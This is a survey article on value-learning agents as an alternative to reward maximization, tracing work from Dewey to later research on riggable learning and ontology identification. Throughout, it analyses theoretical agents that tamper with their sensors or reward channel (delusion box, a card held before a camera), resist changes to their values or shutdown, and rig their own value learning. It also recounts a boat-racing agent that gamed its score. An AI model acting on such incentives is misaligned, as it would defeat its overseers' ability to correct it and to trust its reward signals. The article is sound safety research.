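# Value Learning Agents: Daniel Dewey's Alternative to Reward Maximization and Its Successors

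## Reward maximizers and the value learner Dewey proposed in their place

A value learner is an artificial agent that begins uncertain about what goal it should pursue. It assigns probabilities to many candidate goals, updates them from experience, and acts on the probability-weighted average. Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in *Learning What to Value* (2011) as a replacement for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Dewey was concerned with machines far more capable than people. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that a machine good enough at designing machines would set off a run of self-improvement. Dewey argued that how well human values fared after such a run would depend on what the resulting agents were trying to do.

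### Reward, and an agent that can reach it

In the theory behind the proposal, an agent takes an action and receives an observation at each step, and the full record of both is its interaction history. In reinforcement learning, each observation includes a reward, a number that a person or device sends to indicate how well things are going. A reward maximizer is an agent whose final goal is to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. A utility function is more general. It assigns each history, or each state of the world, a number for how good it is.

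The best-known reward maximizer in this literature is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined as an ideal of general intelligence. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and discards those that fail to reproduce the history so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more. Then it takes the action with the highest expected reward across the weighted programs. No computer can carry out this calculation, but AIXI is still useful to theorists because they can't blame its mistakes on a lack of intelligence.

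AIXI stands outside the world it acts on, unlike any real machine. Also in 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what happens when an agent of this type can interfere with its own inputs. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action and a small program that the box uses to rewrite observations before they reach the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau then compared four agents that share the same underlying design but differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

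The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be its probability that there is one, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. Using the box is therefore better whenever $p > 1/(2-\bar r)$. For example, an agent that expects to earn half the maximum without the box will have switched to using it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

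The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It gains more utility the sooner its observations match some goal, so it has the box play the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success. The prediction-seeking agent gains utility by correctly predicting its next observation, so it has the box produce observations that are easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box constantly. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and observations it has made up itself cannot help it do that. Ring and Orseau present these as arguments rather than finished proofs, and the argument about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly covers only an idealized version that already knows the true environment.

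The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper suggests that a reward maximizer with a perfect supply of fake reward would not be harmless. The environment can now read and overwrite the agent's code, so the agent could lose that supply. Ring and Orseau work through a simplified case in which the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that earns nothing. The best behavior for the reward maximizer is then the same as for an agent whose sole aim is to survive. It can fake the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it can keep watching for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are less able to do this because they have to blind themselves to the environment to enjoy their delusions.

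Dewey reached a similar conclusion with a more general argument. Suppose engineers reward a machine whenever it does something people want. The machine will do what people want, but only as a means to reward, and it will stop once it can get reward more easily or reliably some other way. More careful engineering can change what the machine has to do for reward while the engineers still control it, but the machine's final goal remains the same.

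Dewey's objection is separate from the claim that rewards cannot express what people care about. According to the reward hypothesis, maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify exactly what the hypothesis requires of goals. Dewey's problem would remain even for a goal that met every requirement, because there would still be a gap between the reward the designer intended and the reward the agent receives, and a reward maximizer maximizes the reward it receives.

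### Three decision rules

Dewey wrote the alternatives as three rules for choosing an action. In slightly simplified notation, let $h_{<k}$ be the interaction history before step $k$, let $a$ be an action the agent could take at step $k$, and let $h$ be a complete history that runs to the final step $m$. Then $P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$ is the probability, by the agent's lights, that $h$ is how things will go if it takes $a$ now. Each rule adds up a total over all the complete histories and picks the action with the largest total. For the reward maximizer the total is

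$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,(r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward that arrives at step $k$. The second agent, which Dewey called an observation-utility maximizer, has a fixed utility function $U$ over whole histories in place of the rewards:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,U(h)$$

Although $U$ is part of the agent, Dewey argued that the agent would not rewrite it to give every future the highest score, because it scores possible futures with the $U$ it has now. That includes futures in which it has a different function. A future in which it rewrites $U$ and then sits idle scores badly by the current $U$, so the agent has no reason to choose it. The reward maximizer lacks this protection because $r_k$ to $r_m$ are whatever numbers appear in its history, however they got there.

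Sensor tampering is a harder case, because Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent tampers even though its utility function is fixed. But that function depends only on observations, whereas Dewey's $U$ also depends on actions. If the agent programs a delusion box, that action is part of the history, and a well-designed $U$ would discount whatever the sensors reported afterwards. This seems right, but it depends heavily on $U$ being well designed. Someone has to specify in advance a function that assigns a sensible value to every possible history, including those with tampering.

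The third rule relieves the designers of part of that job. The value learner works with a pool of candidate utility functions and computes

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything in $h$. The designers no longer have to know which function is correct. They have to supply the pool (no small task) and a rule for what counts as evidence for each member of it.

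The probability of $U$ depends on the complete history $h$, including the part that has not happened yet. *Value learners & wireheading*, a commentary on Dewey's paper, illustrates this with a delivery drone that does not know whether its user is at home or at work. Its pool contains two utility functions, one that values a delivery to the home and one that values a delivery to the workplace.

Suppose each utility function has probability 1/2, a correct delivery is worth 1, asking the user reduces utility by 0.1, and the drone learns nothing from the drop-off itself. If the drone guesses, its expected utility is 0.5. If it evaluates asking by its present mixture of utility functions, a delivery to either place is still worth 0.5, so asking has an expected utility of 0.4 and the drone guesses. Under the third rule, the drone instead evaluates each future by what it will have learned in that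 future. If the user answers "home", the home function has probability 1 and a delivery there is worth the full 1. The same is true for "work". Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, so the drone asks.

Nothing in this requires the agent's goal to change along the way. Write $\bar U(h)$ for the inner sum in the third rule. It takes a history and returns a number, so it is itself a utility function over histories, and the third rule is just the second rule with $\bar U$ in place of $U$. For the drone it looks like this:

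| Complete history | $\bar U$ |
|---|---|
| Goes to the home without asking | 0.5 |
| Goes to the workplace without asking | 0.5 |
| Asks, hears "home", goes to the home | 0.9 |
| Asks, hears "home", goes to the workplace | −0.1 |
| Asks, hears "work", goes to the workplace | 0.9 |
| Asks, hears "work", goes to the home | −0.1 |

An engineer could have typed in this table directly and got the same drone. *Value learners & wireheading* says that changing utility functions in response to the history "just gives you back a utility function". So value learning does not expand what an agent can do, but it does provide a way to specify a utility function that nobody could write out line by line.

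Because of this equivalence, the argument against self-rewriting also applies to the value learner. An agent that judges futures by $\bar U$ has no reason to replace $\bar U$. But $\bar U$ includes the rule of evidence $P(U \mid h)$, so the agent has just as much reason to preserve that rule, including any mistakes in it. Dewey also claimed that a value learner could not expect to shift its own probabilities in a direction it preferred, but later authors refuted this.

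The third rule is also impractical, because it looks all the way to the final step $m$, which no real machine could do. Suppose a machine looks only $N$ steps ahead. At the next step its successor will also look $N$ steps ahead, and so will take into account a moment that the present machine ignores. By the present machine's standards, it would be better to modify itself to look $N-1$ steps ahead next time, then $N-2$, and so on. The commentary calls such approximations "sticky". An agent using one sees a planned change in how it evaluates things as unwanted drift in its values, so it has a motive to sabotage the change. The exact rule does not have this defect.

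### Hibbard's alternative, and a more modest principle

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, approached the problem through the agent's sensors. In his 2012 paper *Model-Based Utility Functions*, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its interaction history, then computes utility from that model. The drone's utility would depend on where the model places the parcel and the user, rather than on a message reading "delivered". If the drone fed its own camera a picture of a satisfied customer, the model would still place the parcel on board, so the drone's utility would not increase.

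*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note by Hibbard (2013), connected the delusion box to the experiment behind the word "wireheading". In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let a rat press a bar that sent current into the reward center of its brain. The delusion box is a precise analogy to this for an agent with a reward signal, and Hibbard considered it the natural way to extend the idea to agents without one. The 2012 paper gives examples of model-based agents that decline to delude themselves. Hibbard adds, from introspection, that he avoids methamphetamine because he predicts from his picture of the world that the drug would stop him caring about his health and family, which he cares about now.

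The approach needs an accurate model, which Hibbard illustrates with a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Designers must also describe, before the agent has learned anything, the structures it should look for in its future model, and the 2012 paper concedes that this cannot work in arbitrary environments. Because the agent builds its model from its history, a utility computed from the model is also a function of the history, so Hibbard's agent falls under the second rule too. Hibbard's proposal explains how to tie a utility function to the world behind the sensors but leaves open which function to use, while Dewey's is about finding the right function and mostly assumes that it can be tied to the world.

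Three years later, Dewey returned to rewards with a claim that is easier to defend. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, Dewey (2014) proposed the "reward engineering principle", which holds that as reinforcement-learning systems become more general and more autonomous, designing rewards that produce the behavior people want becomes both more important and more difficult. DeepMind (2020) described much the same effect from the practitioner's side. A weak learning algorithm may miss the loophole in a slightly wrong reward function and settle for something close to what the designer intended, while a very good one can find an intricate solution that is quite different. The principle doesn't depend on any premise about what the agent ultimately wants.

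### Whether trained systems want reward

The agents discussed so far maximize reward by definition. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system with rewards generally does not produce such an agent.

The argument depends on how the usual training algorithms use reward. The algorithm uses it to set the size and direction of an update, which strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The network typically never receives the reward as something to reason about. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins while it works, so the updates strengthen computations about them. The robot may later work out that the button exists and that it could press it. But it has never done so in training, so no update has strengthened that tendency,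 and a robot that cares about tidy floors has no particular motive to start.

The abstract of *Learning What to Value* contradicts this by stating that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Turner has the stronger argument on that narrow point, because defining an agent by a rule is different from training one, and training does not guarantee that the agent follows the rule. This does not refute Dewey's conditional claim that if an agent does maximize reward, human goals are only a means for it.

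*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) grants that a system would presumably get no chance to tamper with its reward mechanism during training, but argues that it could still reason about the mechanism afterwards and come to reinterpret its past rewards as things supplied by that particular piece of hardware. Michael K. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne gave a sharper version of this argument in a 2022 technical paper. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that reward follows the number on the box or that it follows whatever the camera sees. A capable planner has good reason to test them by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the lens, because the gain is enormous if the second hypothesis is true. In The Conversation's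 *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen warned general readers that powerful reinforcement learners would probably start to act against human interests.

That argument is persuasive for an agent that already plans by asking what its reward depends on, but Turner's point was that training need not produce such an agent. A robot that ended up valuing tidy floors could understand the camera and the card and still be uninterested in them. So these replies show how a trained system could become a reward maximizer, but not how likely this is.

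Trained systems do game their scoring, though this bears only indirectly on the question. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept crashing and catching fire, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

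But cheating on a task does not by itself show that an agent's goal is reward. An agent that plans for reward would cheat when it expected to get away with it, but so would an agent that wants the task to count as passed and has no concept of a reward signal behind the pass mark. An agent with neither goal would also cheat if it had learned shortcuts that earned reward in training, as Turner's account predicts when the training tasks have loopholes. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to separate the score from the reward, for instance by offering the agent a way to raise its recorded reward while visibly failing the task.

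The reward engineering principle applies to all three kinds of agent. The differences among them may not matter much to someone deploying one until the agent has a chance to take over the scoring.

Turner's argument also weakens the case for Dewey's value learner. If training with rewards does not reliably make reward an agent's goal, it does not reliably instill Dewey's third rule either. Dewey's equations describe an agent that someone might program directly, but present-day systems get whatever goals they have from training, and nobody has a training procedure guaranteed to produce an agent that weighs utility functions by $P(U \mid h)$.

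## Whether a value learner can steer what it learns

Some utility functions are easier to satisfy than others. An agent following Dewey's third rule would therefore do better if the evidence favored an easy one, and it may be able to arrange that. Dewey addressed this worry in a footnote to *Learning What to Value*, where he said that the agent cannot purposefully change the probability of any utility function if the probabilities obey the axioms of probability theory.

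### When the footnote holds

The footnote is right about one kind of agent. Suppose the agent has a single joint probability distribution that covers both how the world works and which utility function is right, and that it gets $P(U \mid h)$ by conditioning this distribution on $h$. Suppose also that which function is right does not depend on what the agent does. Then for every action $a$

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,P(U \mid h) = P(U \mid h_{<k})$$

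The left side is the probability the agent expects $U$ to have at the end, and the right side is the probability $U$ has now. The agent can still learn. For example, asking a question may move the probability of $U$ from 1/2 to 0 or 1, but the agent has to think those two outcomes equally likely beforehand.

Dewey's rule does not require any of this. It uses one probability function for how histories will unfold and another for which utility function a history supports, and the designers can write the second however they like. The second function's probabilities can add up to 1 for every history, as the axioms demand, while the agent still chooses which history comes about. If the delivery drone treats a "yes" from the user as settling the matter, and the user says yes to whichever address it mentions, the drone can pick its utility function by choosing which address to ask about. With a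 proper joint distribution, it would account for the user's habit and learn nothing from the answer.

For a similar reason, the commentary *Value learners & wireheading* doubts that the footnote gives much safety. It proposes a "magic button" test, which is whether pressing a button that rewrites human brains would have positive expected utility for the agent. The answer may well be yes for a learner that takes its value updates from people and plans around the updates it expects.

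Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, changed what the probabilities depend on. In the version of the formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the right utility function depends on the world and not on the agent's history. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the book, the agent has probabilities over possible worlds and, given each world, over which values are correct. It takes the action with the largest

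$$\sum_w P(w \mid e, a) \sum_U P(U \text{ is right} \mid w)\,U(w)$$

where $w$ is a possible world and $e$ is the evidence so far.

The guide illustrates the difference with an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about something else, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence worse. One commenter objected that shouting "Friendly!" is what creates the positive examples, so torturing the supervisor until he shouts it is a valid generalization from the training data. Another replied that forcing the word out of someone achieves nothing if the agent thinks the word is a consequence of an action being good. The reply is correct about an agent that already has the right causal model, but the objection still applies if the agent has to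 learn that model from labels alone.

Bostrom's formula doesn't supply it either, because a "world" here is a whole course of events, including whatever the agent does. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to realize the values described on a paper in a sealed envelope. The agent has good reason to find out what the paper says, but its goal must refer to the paper as it was at a particular time. Otherwise, its best plan may be to overwrite the description with values that are easier to realize.

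### Present values or future values

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines the same formula. Its main example comes from a comedy sketch. An agent is unsure whether it is right to bake cakes or to kill people, and gives each a probability of 1/2. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask for clarification first. Each cake is worth 1 if baking cakes is right, and each death is worth 1 if killing is right.

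If the agent judges its plans by its present values, it does not ask, just as the drone did not. Those values are split evenly between cake and death, so three deaths score 1.5. Asking scores only 1 on average, because the agent will cause three deaths if the answer is "death" (1.5) but bake one cake if the answer is "cake" (0.5).

A more capable agent of this type could do something worse than avoid questions. Its future selves will pursue different goals from the ones it has now, so it has a reason to prevent the change, and in the extreme case it would remove its own ability to learn. For this reason, Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* includes corrigibility among its open problems. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators see as a correction, even though rational agents by default have reasons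 to resist being shut down or modified.

Dewey's third rule escapes this problem because it judges plans by the values the agent will have later. Asking is worth 1 if the answer is "cake" and 3 if it is "death", or 2 on average, so the agent asks. But suppose it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay split evenly between cake and death, and three deaths are still worth 1.5. So it avoids the question and kills three people. If cakes had been the easy option, it would have given up some utility to ask.

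Value learning faces a dilemma because learning looks like a loss to an agent that judges it by its present values, while an agent that judges it by its future values has an incentive to manipulate it.

The second agent goes wrong because it can predict the answer but does not treat the prediction as evidence. With ordinary beliefs, someone who knows they will believe tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe should believe it today. Armstrong applied the same rule to values, requiring that, whatever the agent does, the expected future probability of each utility function equal its present probability. He called this "conservation of expected ethics." Dewey had taken this property for granted in his footnote, but Armstrong treated it as something the designers have to secure.

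It is also too weak. Suppose either cake or death is easy to make and the other is hard, so the agent can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one. It will find out which is which before it acts, and it expects that if it asks a reliable source, the source will tell it that the hard one is right. Cake and death are symmetrical here, so the probability of each stays at 1/2 on average whether or not the agent asks. But the agent prefers not to ask, because it would then make three of the easy one, for an expected utility of 1.5, whereas if it asked it would make one of the hard one, for a utility of 1.

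Armstrong proposed requiring that the probabilities be conserved conditional on every fact, such as "cake is easy", and not only on average. This closes the loophole, but Armstrong conceded that it was unclear how to design such an agent and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

The second half of the paper tries something cruder. The agent simply maximizes a utility function $u$ until a signal tells it to switch to another function $v$. At the switch, its utility becomes

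$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

plus constants from earlier switches. The middle term subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under $v$, and the last adds what it would have expected to achieve if the signal had failed and it had carried on with $u$. The agent expects the same total either way, so it has no reason to block the switch or to hurry it along.

Armstrong reports an objection from Soares and colleagues that an indifferent agent might not bother to preserve the mechanism for updating its values, or might build subagents that lack it. The agent would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present standards.

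### Ruling out actions that distort the evidence

A year later, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) turned conservation of expected ethics into a restriction on the agent's actions. In the paper's model, a person looks at the state $s$ that the agent has brought about and sends a reward equal to the state's true utility. The reward $r$ that the agent sees can differ from this, because the agent may have interfered with its sensor.

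The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, predicts what will happen, including the probability $B(r \mid s)$ of seeing reward $r$ in state $s$. The second, $C$, is about which utility function is the true one. It contains a prior $C(u)$ for each candidate function $u$ and a probability $C(r \mid s)$ that the true utility of $s$ is $r$. When the agent sees a reward of $r$ in state $s$, it discards every candidate that gives $s$ a different value.

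Without a further restriction, this agent is effectively a reward maximizer. Every candidate utility function consistent with the observation assigns $s$ the value $r$, so after updating, the agent values the state at exactly the reward it observed.

Everitt and Hutter show the effect with a chess-playing agent that can end up in a neutral position or lose. Its two candidate utility functions both score the neutral position at 0. The correct one has a prior of 2/3 and scores losing at −1, while the other has a prior of 1/3 and scores losing at +1. The agent can lose deliberately and set its sensor to read 1 whatever happens. Only the incorrect function is compatible with that reading, so its probability rises to 1. By that function, losing is worth 1 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent chooses to lose.

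The restriction permits an action only if $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward and every state that might result. The agent must assign each reward the same probability it would have if rewards came straight from the true utility function. Fixing the sensor at 1 breaks this condition because the agent is then certain to see a 1, but gives only a 1/3 probability to losing really being worth 1.

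The proof that this removes the incentive is short. Write $C(r \mid s, u)$ for the probability of reward $r$ if $u$ is the true utility function, which is 1 if $u$ gives $s$ the value $r$ and 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, seeing $r$ multiplies the probability of $u$ by $C(r \mid s, u)$ and divides it by $C(r \mid s)$. To find the probability the agent expects $u$ to end up with, weight each result by $B(r \mid s)$, the chance of seeing that reward, and add them up. For a permitted action the weight cancels the divisor, which leaves

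$$C(u)\sum_r C(r \mid s, u) = C(u)$$

because $u$ gives $s$ exactly one value. So the agent cannot expect to change the probability of any utility function, and the value of an action $a$ reduces to

$$\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

in which the observed reward no longer appears. For the chess player, losing is now worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so it tries not to lose.

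Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could work normally, reverse the sign of the reward, or stick at the lowest or highest reading. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reading. The restricted agent had ten candidate utility functions, and under most settings it could only take actions that led to states with a working sensor.

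The method is attractive because nobody has to list the ways of tampering in advance. But the theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The agent gets its evidence after its only decision, too late to use it, and it ranks the permitted actions as it would if it judged everything by its present values. The hard part of the dilemma is making an agent want to learn for the sake of later decisions without wanting to steer what it learns, and Everitt and Hutter left that to future work.

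They also assumed that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is working, which the designers have to ensure. In the simulation, they ensured it by deriving $C$ from two states they knew were free of tampering. A real designer might not have such states, or might be wrong about which states are free of tampering.

Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Hutter and two colleagues showed in 2017 how badly an agent can do without trustworthy reference points. In their model, the reward channel may be corrupt, and the agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state. It therefore cannot distinguish a good state from a bad one in which a fault reports a high reward. If the agent can assume nothing about where the faults lie, its worst-case loss compared with the best policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. More observations of the same type do not help, but feedback about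 one state that the agent can receive in another does. For instance, a supervisor might judge a dangerous situation from a safe one. The agent can then cross-check its sources and, if enough of them are reliable, recover the true rewards.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) is about agents that act many times while they learn. Its "reward functions" assign a number to a complete history, so they are utility functions in the sense used here.

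A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions affect the average of the utility functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker has a utility of 10 if banking is the right career, while becoming a doctor has a utility of only 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

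A process is uninfluenceable if the right utility function is a fact about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. Formally, there have to be probabilities $P(U \mid \mu)$ such that

$$P(U \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(U \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ is an environment, meaning a rule for how the world responds to anything the agent might do. Bostrom's possible worlds include the agent's choices, but $\mu$ does not, and so the agent has nothing to push on. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents are sure to agree. Asking either one then just reveals what both of them think.

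A process can also fall between these cases, so that the agent can influence it but not rig it. Suppose all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is 1/2, so the average result is the same. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the right career depends on which parent the child asks, not on any fact settled beforehand.

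An agent can exploit such a process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and by default the agent wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is not riggable. The agent swaps because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

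A riggable learning process can also lead an agent to accept a certain loss. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whatever the right career turns out to be, the child still asks her and scores $10 - 1 = 9$ as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse under both utility functions. Armstrong and colleagues proved that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its utility functions that preserves weighted averages makes the best policy accept a loss of this kind. An agent with a riggable process may therefore avoid such losses under its current utility functions but accept one after a relabelling. If the process is not riggable, the best policy never accepts such a loss.

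Their remedy is to make the agent learn from what would have happened if it had followed some fixed default policy. They explain this with their own envelope example. An agent told to maximize the reward function that was in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests a looser version, in which the agent predicts its value updates using a model that ignores the effects of its own actions. That model "doesn't have to be right, it just has to exist".

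Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a grid of twelve squares. Money is one step north of the starting point, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats whichever career she would name as the right one. The standard agent gives the two careers equal probability until it actually asks a parent, then updates on the first answer it gets.

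| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent learns to do | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |

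In the first case, the standard agent can already predict the mother's answer, but the answer doesn't count until the agent walks over and hears it. In the second, it avoids a question that it can predict will get an unfavorable answer, and it scores well by its own measure, at 4.9. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and scores 5.2 by the same measure. When the two parents were certain to agree, both agents learned the same policy and received the same reward.

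The experimenters stipulated that the mother is right, and the true rewards in the table depend on that. So the results show how much an agent can lose by steering its learning once the right source is settled, but not how to choose the source. The counterfactual agent also had an unusually easy task, since it either knew what the mother would say or could ask her. A real agent might have to work out what people would have said in a world where it was never switched on.

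Armstrong and colleagues also caution that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers therefore have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Part of the appeal of value learning was that designers would not have to get everything right beforehand, and its safest form offers less of that advantage.

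Everitt and Hutter took the opposite approach to the problem of later changes in a 2019 paper, which they then revised with Krakovna and Ramana Kumar. Under what they call current-reward-function optimization, the agent scores every future with its current reward function, which gives it the protection Dewey claimed for a fixed utility function. But because the agent judges by its present values, it has a reason to prevent a change it foresees to its reward function. Everitt and Hutter's solution is to have the agent plan as though its current function will stay in force. People can then change the function without resistance, but like Armstrong's indifferent agent, this one has no particular reason to keep the means of changing it working.

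## Whether human values can be recovered from evidence

Protecting the evidence from tampering does not determine what it shows about human values. Dewey left the designers to supply both the pool of utility functions and the rule for judging those functions by the evidence. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares gave an early list of what supplying them would require. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, released the paper in January 2015. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a workshop on AI ethics accepted a revised version the next year.

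Soares started from image recognition. Nobody can write down a formal rule for spotting a cat in a video, but people can train a system to do it with labeled examples. Perhaps they could also train a system on outcomes labeled good or bad.

### What labeled examples leave open

Even a very simple goal, such as having a machine make as much diamond as possible, causes problems. Researchers like this example because diamond seems to have a precise definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that one can measure the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

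In Soares's example, the programmers treat atoms as the basic parts of the world. They label outcomes by counting carbon atoms, and they build a tool that finds atoms in the machine's model of the world. Then the machine discovers nuclear physics. Its new model is built from protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms, so the tool finds no carbon. Every outcome now scores the same under the machine's best theory, so it acts on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere in its universe.

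This is the ontology identification problem, and more computing power does not solve it. *Ontology identification*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes a machine that has a hypercomputer but can consider only simulations of 1900-era physics. None of these simulations matches the real universe, however many the machine runs. Soares suggested that a system might reinterpret its original training data whenever it found a better model, but thought that this needed new ideas. The problem seems solvable in principle. Chemists still recognized diamonds after the discovery of the nucleus, so an acceptable translation between the old and new models exists, but we lack a general rule for finding it.

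Labeled examples can also fit a concept other than the intended one. Soares retells a parable in which a classifier seems to learn to pick out photographs of woods with tanks in them. It has actually learned to measure brightness, because the tank photographs were all taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one. A value learner trained on happy people (rated high) and suffering people (rated low) could come to value anything human-shaped that proclaims its happiness, and so build animatronic dolls. The training data might not rule this out, since the programmers might never have thought to include a doll labeled worthless.

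Soares wanted the learner to notice when its data contained little information about something important, and to ask about it. But any data set leaves out an enormous number of things, so the learner might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and not ask whether brains matter until long after the programmers had lost interest. Taylor et al. (2016) called this problem inductive ambiguity identification and listed it first in a MIRI research agenda.

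A system that understood people would know to ask about brains before asking about breezes. Soares therefore considered designating part of the system's world model as a model of its operator and extracting the operator's preferences from it. But the operator's preferences depend on the operator's beliefs. Suppose a friend of the operator has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon them somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. In both cases, it reports that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second option, and a system that learned from that reaction would learn to abandon friends.

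### What choices reveal about someone who chooses well

The existing technique closest to Soares's operator model is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, they pointed out that the reward function is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data on behavior would not single it out. A constant reward, for example, fits any behavior, because every action is optimal if all outcomes are worth the same. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick a reward under which the observed behavior beats every alternative by a margin. This excludes the constant reward, but only by convention, since nothing in the behavior shows that the margin was wide.

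Several other changes to a reward function also leave optimal behavior as it was. One is multiplying it by a positive number. Another is adding a constant at every step, although *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that this is harmless only if the person cannot affect how long the episode lasts. (A player who gets an extra point per turn has a reason to stall.)

Rescaling a reward function is usually treated as trivial, and it is for an agent that maximizes only that function. It matters more for Dewey's agent, which averages over many candidate functions. Multiplying one candidate by 1,000 doesn't change the behavior it predicts for an optimal person, but it can make that candidate outweigh all the others in the average.

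A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and let

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The new reward pays for entering a state with high $\Phi$ and takes the payment back on leaving it. Along any route the payments cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting point.

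For instance, suppose a kiosk in a park sells coffee. One reward function gives 1 for getting coffee. Another gives 1 for entering the park, 0 for getting coffee and −1 for leaving without it. With no discounting, both functions give a total of 1 for entering and getting coffee, 0 for entering and leaving without it, and 0 for staying out. An observer could not tell from a person's visits to this park which function the person had.

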